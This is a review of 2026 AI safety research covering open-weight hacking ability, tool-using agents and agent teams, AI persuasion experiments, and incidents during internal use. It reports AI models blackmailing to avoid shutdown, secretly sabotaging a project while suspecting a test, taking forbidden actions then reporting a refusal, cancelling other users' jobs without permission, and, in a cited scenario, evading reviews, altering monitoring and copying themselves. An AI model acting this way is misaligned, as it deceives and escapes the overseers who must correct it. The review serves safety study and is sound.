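Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker would hardly notice the difference, since a model that solves four in five such tasks is already very useful. Filtering probably did so little because exploiting a flaw uses skills that any good coding model needs, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program crashes. Facts about how to grow a particular pathogen are easier to separate from the rest of biology, so filtering looks more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks.

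*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Filtering did more to serve that aim, because the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test and the released version does not. Moonshot could therefore meet its standard, which is relative to other models, with a change that left most of the danger in place.

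Moonshot published a comparison with and without the removal, which few developers have done. It does not show whether someone could restore the lost 9.5 points by training the released model on security material. Much of that material is public, so a determined group could collect it again.

Tests of K3 suggest how far further training can go. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

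Three months later Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the same model with much more training after pretraining. Its score on Moonshot's test more than doubled, even with the security data removed. The governments' assessment may have been accurate for K3, but it was a poor guide to what K3 could do with more training. K3's weights are public, and a state or a rival company could afford that much training, though few criminals could.

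Further training barely improved hacking in the gpt-oss study but greatly improved it in Kimi K3, probably because the training differed in scale. Wallace and colleagues added narrow hacking practice to a model that OpenAI had already trained extensively to act as an agent, while Moonshot trained K3 further across hundreds of kinds of task. A worst-case test therefore covers only attackers whose resources are close to what the testers assumed.

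### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

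The lag seems to be longer in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Ability | Open models | Lag | Source |
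|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |

These figures depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may train towards the public questions, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. AISI, however, probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased closed models, which may be further ahead.

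The lag matters because the US government's voluntary testing framework exempts open-weight models. Open models are weaker than closed ones at any given moment, and the exemption could be defended on that basis, but they reach the same ability within a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability dangerous enough to restrict the model to trusted defenders. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found could also build complete attacks on software flaws without human help. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen their safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

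If open models stay six or seven months behind closed models at hacking, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy network by about the middle of 2027. This projection is rough, and AISI cautions that its own estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026. A government that wanted to examine such a model before release would need a rule based on what the model can do, because a rule based on its rank among other models would keep exempting it.

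The delay still has value, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview during its restricted release. But fixes protect people only once they are installed, and until then an attacker with an open model can learn from them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public in the code but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

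### Recorded misuse

Much of the detailed public evidence of criminals and spies using AI agents concerns closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe points to two Anthropic reports, one on a criminal who used Claude to break into organisations and one on an espionage campaign that Claude largely carried out. Anthropic could write these reports because the attackers were using its servers.

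Nobody keeps such records for a model that runs on an attacker's own computers. Investigators usually learn of misuse only if they capture the attacker's software. In July 2025, for example, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which used an open-weight Qwen model to generate the commands it ran on infected computers. Even in that case, the attackers used a copy hosted by Hugging Face instead of running their own.

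So a count of known incidents would make closed models look more dangerous than open ones, even if criminals used open models more. Saxe predicts that open models will let criminals manage teams of hacking agents without any provider seeing, and low prices make this more plausible. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

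### The case for publishing weights

Open models have substantial benefits. AISI, which warns about their risks, also says that an organisation can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Open models can also meet needs for which few companies would build a closed product. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by a long-standing advocate of open software, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

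Open models also help defenders. Moonshot argues that organisations can use them to check their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review. Restricted access, as with Mythos Preview, helps the defenders a company selects but leaves out most small organisations.

Limited information about training data weakens the argument from outside scrutiny. Anyone can study an open model's behaviour and parameters, but Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. Outsiders therefore can't directly check what Moonshot removed.

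The most influential argument for releasing model weights is that the marginal risk is small when similar models are already public. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level, so withholding gpt-oss would have denied an attacker very little. The altered version of gpt-oss did slightly better than other open models on some tests, but Wallace and colleagues had not altered those models in the same way, so the real difference may have been even smaller.

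The argument is sound if the models in the comparison are equally easy to misuse. Maier reports that Moonshot partly justified releasing K3.1 Pro by noting that it was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That is a poor comparison, because the developers of closed models can watch for attacks and cut off attackers. DeepSeek's open model is a fairer baseline.

Even with a fair baseline, small increases in risk can add up, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning everything an attacker could do with the model.

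*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), a security newsletter, concludes that governments can no longer keep advanced hacking ability away from malicious users and that organisations should strengthen their defences. The advice is sensible given how short the lag is. It is a less persuasive reason to stop testing open models, because defenders could still learn from a test before release what to expect and how soon. The argument also applies mainly to hacking, where defenders can fix software within days or weeks. A society can't prepare for a new pathogen that quickly, so even a few months' delay in publishing a model that could help create one may be quite valuable.

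## Experiments on agents and teams of agents

A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out once it has tools, and a team of agents may miss a danger that a single agent would have caught. Researchers have shown both effects in controlled experiments, but the size of each effect varies greatly with the model and the scaffold.

### Why a safety result may not carry over

A scaffold can turn a model into an agent without changing the model's parameters. A chatbot that complies with a request to steal patient records can only explain how to do it, while an agent with access to the hospital's database can copy them. An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do, and its memory can carry an error from one task into the next.

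OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models remembered instructions less well over long sessions. It also reports that steps can look acceptable individually and still lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. A test that scores one answer at a time would miss this.

The scaffold also affects how capable a model appears. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to a figure Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that the model scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

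According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The adapted setup raised the earlier GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the run cost about $7,000 less.

These scores measure ability rather than harm, because the games involve nothing dangerous. But a hacking test that uses a basic scaffold could understate a model's ability in the same way.

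### The same request with and without tools

The cleanest comparison of chatbots with agents comes from chemistry. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave four OpenAI models 50 requests for ways to make a compound more harmful, such as more toxic or corrosive. They tested the models on their own and inside five published scaffolds for scientific work. They made each request three times and counted it as a safety failure if any answer was harmful.

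On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to one of the 50 direct requests, but inside DrugAgent, a scaffold for drug discovery, it gave harmful answers to 36. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each scaffold changed the share of direct requests that got a harmful answer. One request equals two points, so the small changes mean little.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
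|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the four models, looks safe in every scaffold until the researchers use an automated attack that keeps rewording a request based on the model's previous answers. This attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6 Luna alone and on 8% to 30% inside the scaffolds. For GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. But CACTUS lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%.

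Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the answers, and no chemists checked whether the suggestions would work. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether the models will help, but weak evidence about how dangerous that help is. It also doesn't show which part of a scaffold causes the effect.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on a public set of harmful tasks, adding the parts of an agent setup one at a time. In plain chat, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the tasks. Telling it to behave as an agent, without giving it tools, made almost no difference. When the researchers made tools available but told the model to reply in words, refusals fell to between 40% and 55%, depending on the instructions. When they told it to use the tools, refusals fell to 10%.

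With tools present, refusals fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 points. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful than in chat before the model refused. The researchers scored chat answers with a language model and tool use with a program that looked for the harmful action, so some of the drop could come from the scoring.

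*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. When they had tools, the models took unsafe actions on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests they refused in chat. Safety reminders in the instructions lowered the rate of unsafe actions from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

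Command R 7B had the lowest rate because it used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests. Every one of those uses was unsafe, so a more capable successor that used tools more readily could do much worse.

Larger commercial models have the same weakness. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes took a forbidden action, such as looking up confidential patient records, and then ended with a message refusing the request. Even when the instructions stressed safety, this happened 219 times. A tester who read only the final message would have recorded a refusal each time. *Mind the GAP* also describes an earlier experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the requests. It had refused the same requests in chat.

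Training probably explains much of this gap. In a 2025 simulation, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude why*, from Anthropic, attributes this largely to the company's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. Anthropic later changed the training, and reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in that test.

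Passing one test is limited evidence that a model is safe, since a developer can train it on similar scenarios without making it safer elsewhere. Anthropic found that such training lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve results on a broader assessment. Teaching the model to reason about ethical dilemmas worked better on both measures. Adding descriptions of tools to chat exercises also helped slightly, though the exercises never required them.

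Some scaffolds make little difference to a model's safety scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models through more than 60,000 evaluations of bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusal of harmless requests. Two of the three scaffolds changed the overall safety score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of a model, lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently in large part because the splitting removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions.

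The average effects were small, but effects differed widely between models. On flattery, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The small averages are consistent with Rodríguez and colleagues' findings, because Gringras measured models' answers, while the large drops in refusal appeared when a model had a harmful action available.

### Teams with a shared goal

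Companies increasingly divide a large job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent running on the same model. The experiments used five Claude models and tasks in which a safety goal conflicted with a business goal.

In the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. Meeting the business goal meant treating at most 14 patients.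 The program could not meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how many deaths to accept in order to cut costs.

In the second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. It was supposed to limit misinformation to 5% of the list while attracting five million views, but most of the popular articles were false.

Each team had a project manager that divided the work and eight programmers that could not message one another. The table shows the single agent's score on the safety goal minus the team's, in percentage points.

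| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

A gap of 59 points means the Mythos Preview teams missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent did. The same model had the smallest gap on the news task, so an operator couldn't have used the teams' results on one task to predict how they would behave on the other.

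Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less to prevent a harm because it seems to be someone else's job. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. The single agent's advantage on the sepsis task averaged 24 points across the five models, and 4 points after the researchers accounted for the three behaviours.

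On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the advantage only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap. Even the sepsis result does not prove causation, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed whether agents tested and fixed the program.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably help. The researchers had agents review each other's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems, and in another version told every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety. They also tried a group chat, which helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

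The most reliable remedy combined two measures. One agent was made responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any agent's work, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the tasks. With both measures, Mythos Preview teams caught more sepsis patients than the single agent. On the news task, teams using both came within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

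The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for unethical requests such as evading sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models. The study covered only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

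### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people and had to share a scarce resource. It compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could communicate. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

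| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a queue for software changes | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients share a clinic's calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

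In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. An agent often placed the order before reading a message about the request that another agent had already sent.

The teams failed in different ways. In the computing budget experiment, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic experiment, when Opus 5 teams missed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts in 80% of cases, so lack of information was usually not the problem.

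A group of agents could also score well while its members behaved badly. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, because the score measured the total value of the work and not whether the agents had permission.

Different remedies helped in each setting. A team lead helped with the computing budget. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's teams to 95.3%, above the coordinator's result. For group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without it.

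These remedies require someone to control the shared system. Agents acting for strangers may meet on a booking site where nobody can appoint a leader. The coordinator is also an idealised comparison, since rival companies would be unlikely to trust one shared agent with their plans.

### How far the simulations bear on catastrophe

None of these experiments simulated a catastrophe. The patients were fictional, the chemistry requests concerned single compounds, and the failures in *Worse Together* were mostly wasted work and missed appointments. Paliskara and colleagues argue that poor coordination could contribute to catastrophic risk, but they cite earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves.

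The measured rates also can't be applied to real use, because Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately made the goals incompatible and other researchers search for scenarios in which models fail. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a fictional research project in 11 of 20 runs, while eleven other models between them did so once in 220 runs. The researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, and in 12 of its runs Gemini wrote that it might be in a test.

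The failures could arise in the same way in systems where more is at stake. If nobody checks a finished system as a whole, the consequences depend on what it controls, so the same lapse that spoils a sepsis program could be far worse in software for a power grid. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also describes real incidents in 2026 in which agents coordinated or copied each other's misconduct. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the team results as products of the laboratory, though they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

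The chemistry results are more directly relevant to severe misuse, because refusals are one of the main safeguards against it. But developers also run separate filters for weapons-related requests, and these might work regardless of the scaffold. Testing this would require more dangerous requests than the 50 Lee and colleagues used, and experts to judge the answers.

### What developers test now

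The largest developers test their models as agents. Anthropic looks for blackmail, sabotage and similar behaviour in simulated workplaces, but concedes that its methods can't yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own initiative. OpenAI tests for unintended communication between agents. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test also used agents.

OpenAI has extended its tests to longer tasks. In 2026 it paused internal access to a long-running model after the model misbehaved in ways existing tests had missed. It built new tests from those failures and found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in later use. It also replayed some of the earlier tasks with a monitor that follows a whole session, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions.

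Developers' tests are less likely to cover scaffolds built by other companies, or agents that meet while working for different users. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no published safety results of their own. Lee and colleagues recommend that agent builders retest an agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or surrounding software change, and run the same test on the bare model for comparison.

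Many businesses can afford a comparison using 50 requests, but testing a team of agents costs much more. An Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens in one pass through 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios. The EU's one-third rule gives businesses little reason to spend the money, because adding a scaffold requires no training and so would not normally make a business the provider of a new model.

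## Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can also help people judge whether to exclude a whole category of harm. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, while Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation. In 2026, researchers found that in a single conversation AI could change people's opinions more than expert humans could, but that a chatbot arguing covertly for eight weeks hardly changed people's opinions.

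Persuasion and manipulation overlap, but *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. Most experiments measure how far opinions move, which doesn't show whether the AI used reasons or deception.

### Why OpenAI and Google chose differently

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework set its highest persuasion threshold at a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the persuasion category because it did not fit the new criteria, and left the risk to the Model Spec, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse.

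In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI that persuasion needs a response from society as a whole, but argues that OpenAI still has its own responsibility.

Google similarly expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks that social defences could work against large-scale misuse. It treats these as reasons to avoid very costly security for the model's files, but it still keeps the threshold because it identified manipulation in its early research as one of the areas where future models are most likely to cause severe harm.

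Before releasing a model that reached the threshold, Google would have to argue in writing that the remaining risk was acceptable. Google still calls the threshold exploratory, though, and may change it substantially.

OpenAI was still applying its 2025 framework in September 2026 and has continued the measures it uses instead of a threshold. It revised the Model Spec in the autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found its approach similar to the previous version's. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that led the company to ban accounts promoting a fake think tank.

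### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison with human experts. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

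The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. There were also 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

AI moved opinions about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions and how much further AI moved them. The last row compares debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows combine all three experiments.

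| Persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They still lost, apparently because the AI could write much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with them.

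That limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. People were poor at noticing when a partner made things up. Developers therefore can't rely on users to reject a persuasive model's false claims.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that people may behave differently when they have more than £1 to lose.

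When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a new donation test after about four and a half months, the researchers could not detect an effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

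In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

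Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. With 3,160 people divided among three groups, a 1-point effect is hard to distinguish from no effect.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a strong reason not to treat the results against debate champions as a forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people for their attention, which a persuader outside an experiment would first have to win.

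The covert and open treatments differed in how much the AI argued as well as in secrecy, so the experiment doesn't show that secrecy itself weakens persuasion. The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the policy, which many people may rarely do, while the open conversation was entirely about it. If the number of claims drives persuasion, the covert chatbot may have failed mainly because it had few chances to make them.

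*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories, fits this explanation. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, but telling the AI to argue without evidence did. So a persuader may be about as effective when it is open about its aim, and much less effective if staying covert means using fewer arguments.

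An AI can also hide its identity while arguing openly. Linch reports that researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of users, and some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. So the covert chatbot's weak result doesn't apply to every kind of deception, although these readers had also chosen to pay attention.

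It also may not apply when users ask for advice. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged its role in their decision. This is harmless when the advice is good, but people might be just as unlikely to acknowledge the influence of bad advice.

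### What a large-scale harm would require

AI has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. In survey experiments with 19,145 people, leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). But when one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI to text voters, only 1.7% replied (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

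Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and gets the same response rate, so about 17,000 people reply. If the AI persuaded all of them as much as the open conversation did in the eight-week experiment, about 3,600 people would change sides on the issue, or 0.36% of those texted. If the effect then faded as much as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 500 would still hold the new view months later. Even this estimate is high, because many people who reply would not stay for a full conversation, and a vote is probably harder to change than an opinion on one policy.

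AI doesn't make this kind of campaign dramatically cheaper either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which Simon cites, estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The AI estimate accounts for both the cost of getting a message to voters and the chance that they would accept it.

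The company behind a popular chatbot already has people's attention. If it secretly adjusted a chatbot with 100 million users, and the 1-point estimate held for all of them, it would sway a million people, which could decide a close national vote. The company would have to hide the change from its own staff and from outside testers. Frameworks are poorly suited to this danger because they mostly address misuse by outsiders, and here the company itself would be the manipulator.

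How long the effect must last depends on the harm. A lasting change in a country's politics would probably take repeated conversations, and researchers don't yet know whether the effects of those conversations add up. Changing an election result or starting a bank run only requires people to hold a belief long enough to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers who tested the debaters, found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But the fact-heavy conversations that work best at changing opinions worked less well at changing actions, so a developer that measured only changes in opinion could miss a model that is good at getting people to act.

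For the harm to last, opponents would also have to fail to answer effectively. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed conspiracy theories with an AI that argued for or against them. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, though telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Lasting mass harm is therefore more likely where one company or government controls most of what people hear. People who have already changed their minds may also see no reason to seek a correction.

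There is little sign of such harm so far. Tadepalli notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since many things affect elections and advertisements differ from conversations. Tadepalli also points out that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. The Russian campaign of 2026 appears to have reached small audiences too. But these are the operations OpenAI caught, and skilled operators may have escaped notice or used open-weight models.

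Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, gives real-world evidence more weight than the laboratory results. Linch's best guess is that AI is, overall, more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional.

### How serious a risk OpenAI excluded

The evidence on mass political persuasion does not show that OpenAI excluded a tail risk. The models in these experiments had a large effect. Among people who opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. But the models were still well short of OpenAI's old highest threshold, which was the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

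Frequent but less severe harm is more plausible. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that state-linked workers use AI to get hired under false identities and that extremist groups use it to expand recruitment. These examples show that people misuse AI to influence others, but not how often they succeed or how much damage they do.

Persuasion aimed at a few important people could still be a tail risk. Someone who convinces one engineer to hand over a password, or one official to approve a dangerous release, doesn't need to reach millions of people or keep them convinced for months. In one of AISI's tests, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. Neither the debate experiments nor the eight-week study tested anything like this. To test for it, researchers would need to run realistic simulations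 with trained staff who have something to lose, and follow people through repeated conversations with the same AI.

The gap between laboratory and real-world results gives OpenAI a reasonable argument for monitoring persuasion after release instead of setting a threshold. But OpenAI can't monitor copies of its open-weight models, and its monitoring offers little protection if the company itself is the manipulator. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its research categories, an option Mowshowitz raises. That would have kept it under study without committing OpenAI to a threshold it did not know how to set.

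## Incidents during training, testing and internal use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research predicted that AI companies would use their most capable models internally before anyone else could, and that few rules would cover this use. In 2026, models from at least three companies attacked other organisations' computer systems during tests. No deaths or large losses followed, but the tests often fell outside the rules and monitoring that apply to released models.

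### Two scenarios for models kept inside a company

Stix and colleagues gave two reasons why a company might keep its best model to itself. A model that can do an AI researcher's job may be worth more to its developer when used internally than when sold, and keeping it private stops competitors from using it or learning how good it is. This has some precedent, since GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

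Stix and colleagues also expected internal models to have weaker safeguards. Companies invest in safeguards partly to protect their reputation and attract customers, which matters less when only employees use the model. An internal model might also have access to the company's code, computing power and the software that trains its successors. They called this speculative, because companies published very little about internal use.

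One of their two main scenarios is loss of control. A company uses a model to build a better model, which helps build the next one, until people can no longer check each model properly. If one of these models is scheming, it could sabotage safety research, alter the monitoring systems or make hidden copies of itself. The model doesn't have to start out with bad aims. In one example, a model told to improve AI research gets around reviews and rules that slow it down. Training rewards this evasion because it helps the model succeed, and the evasion becomes a habit.

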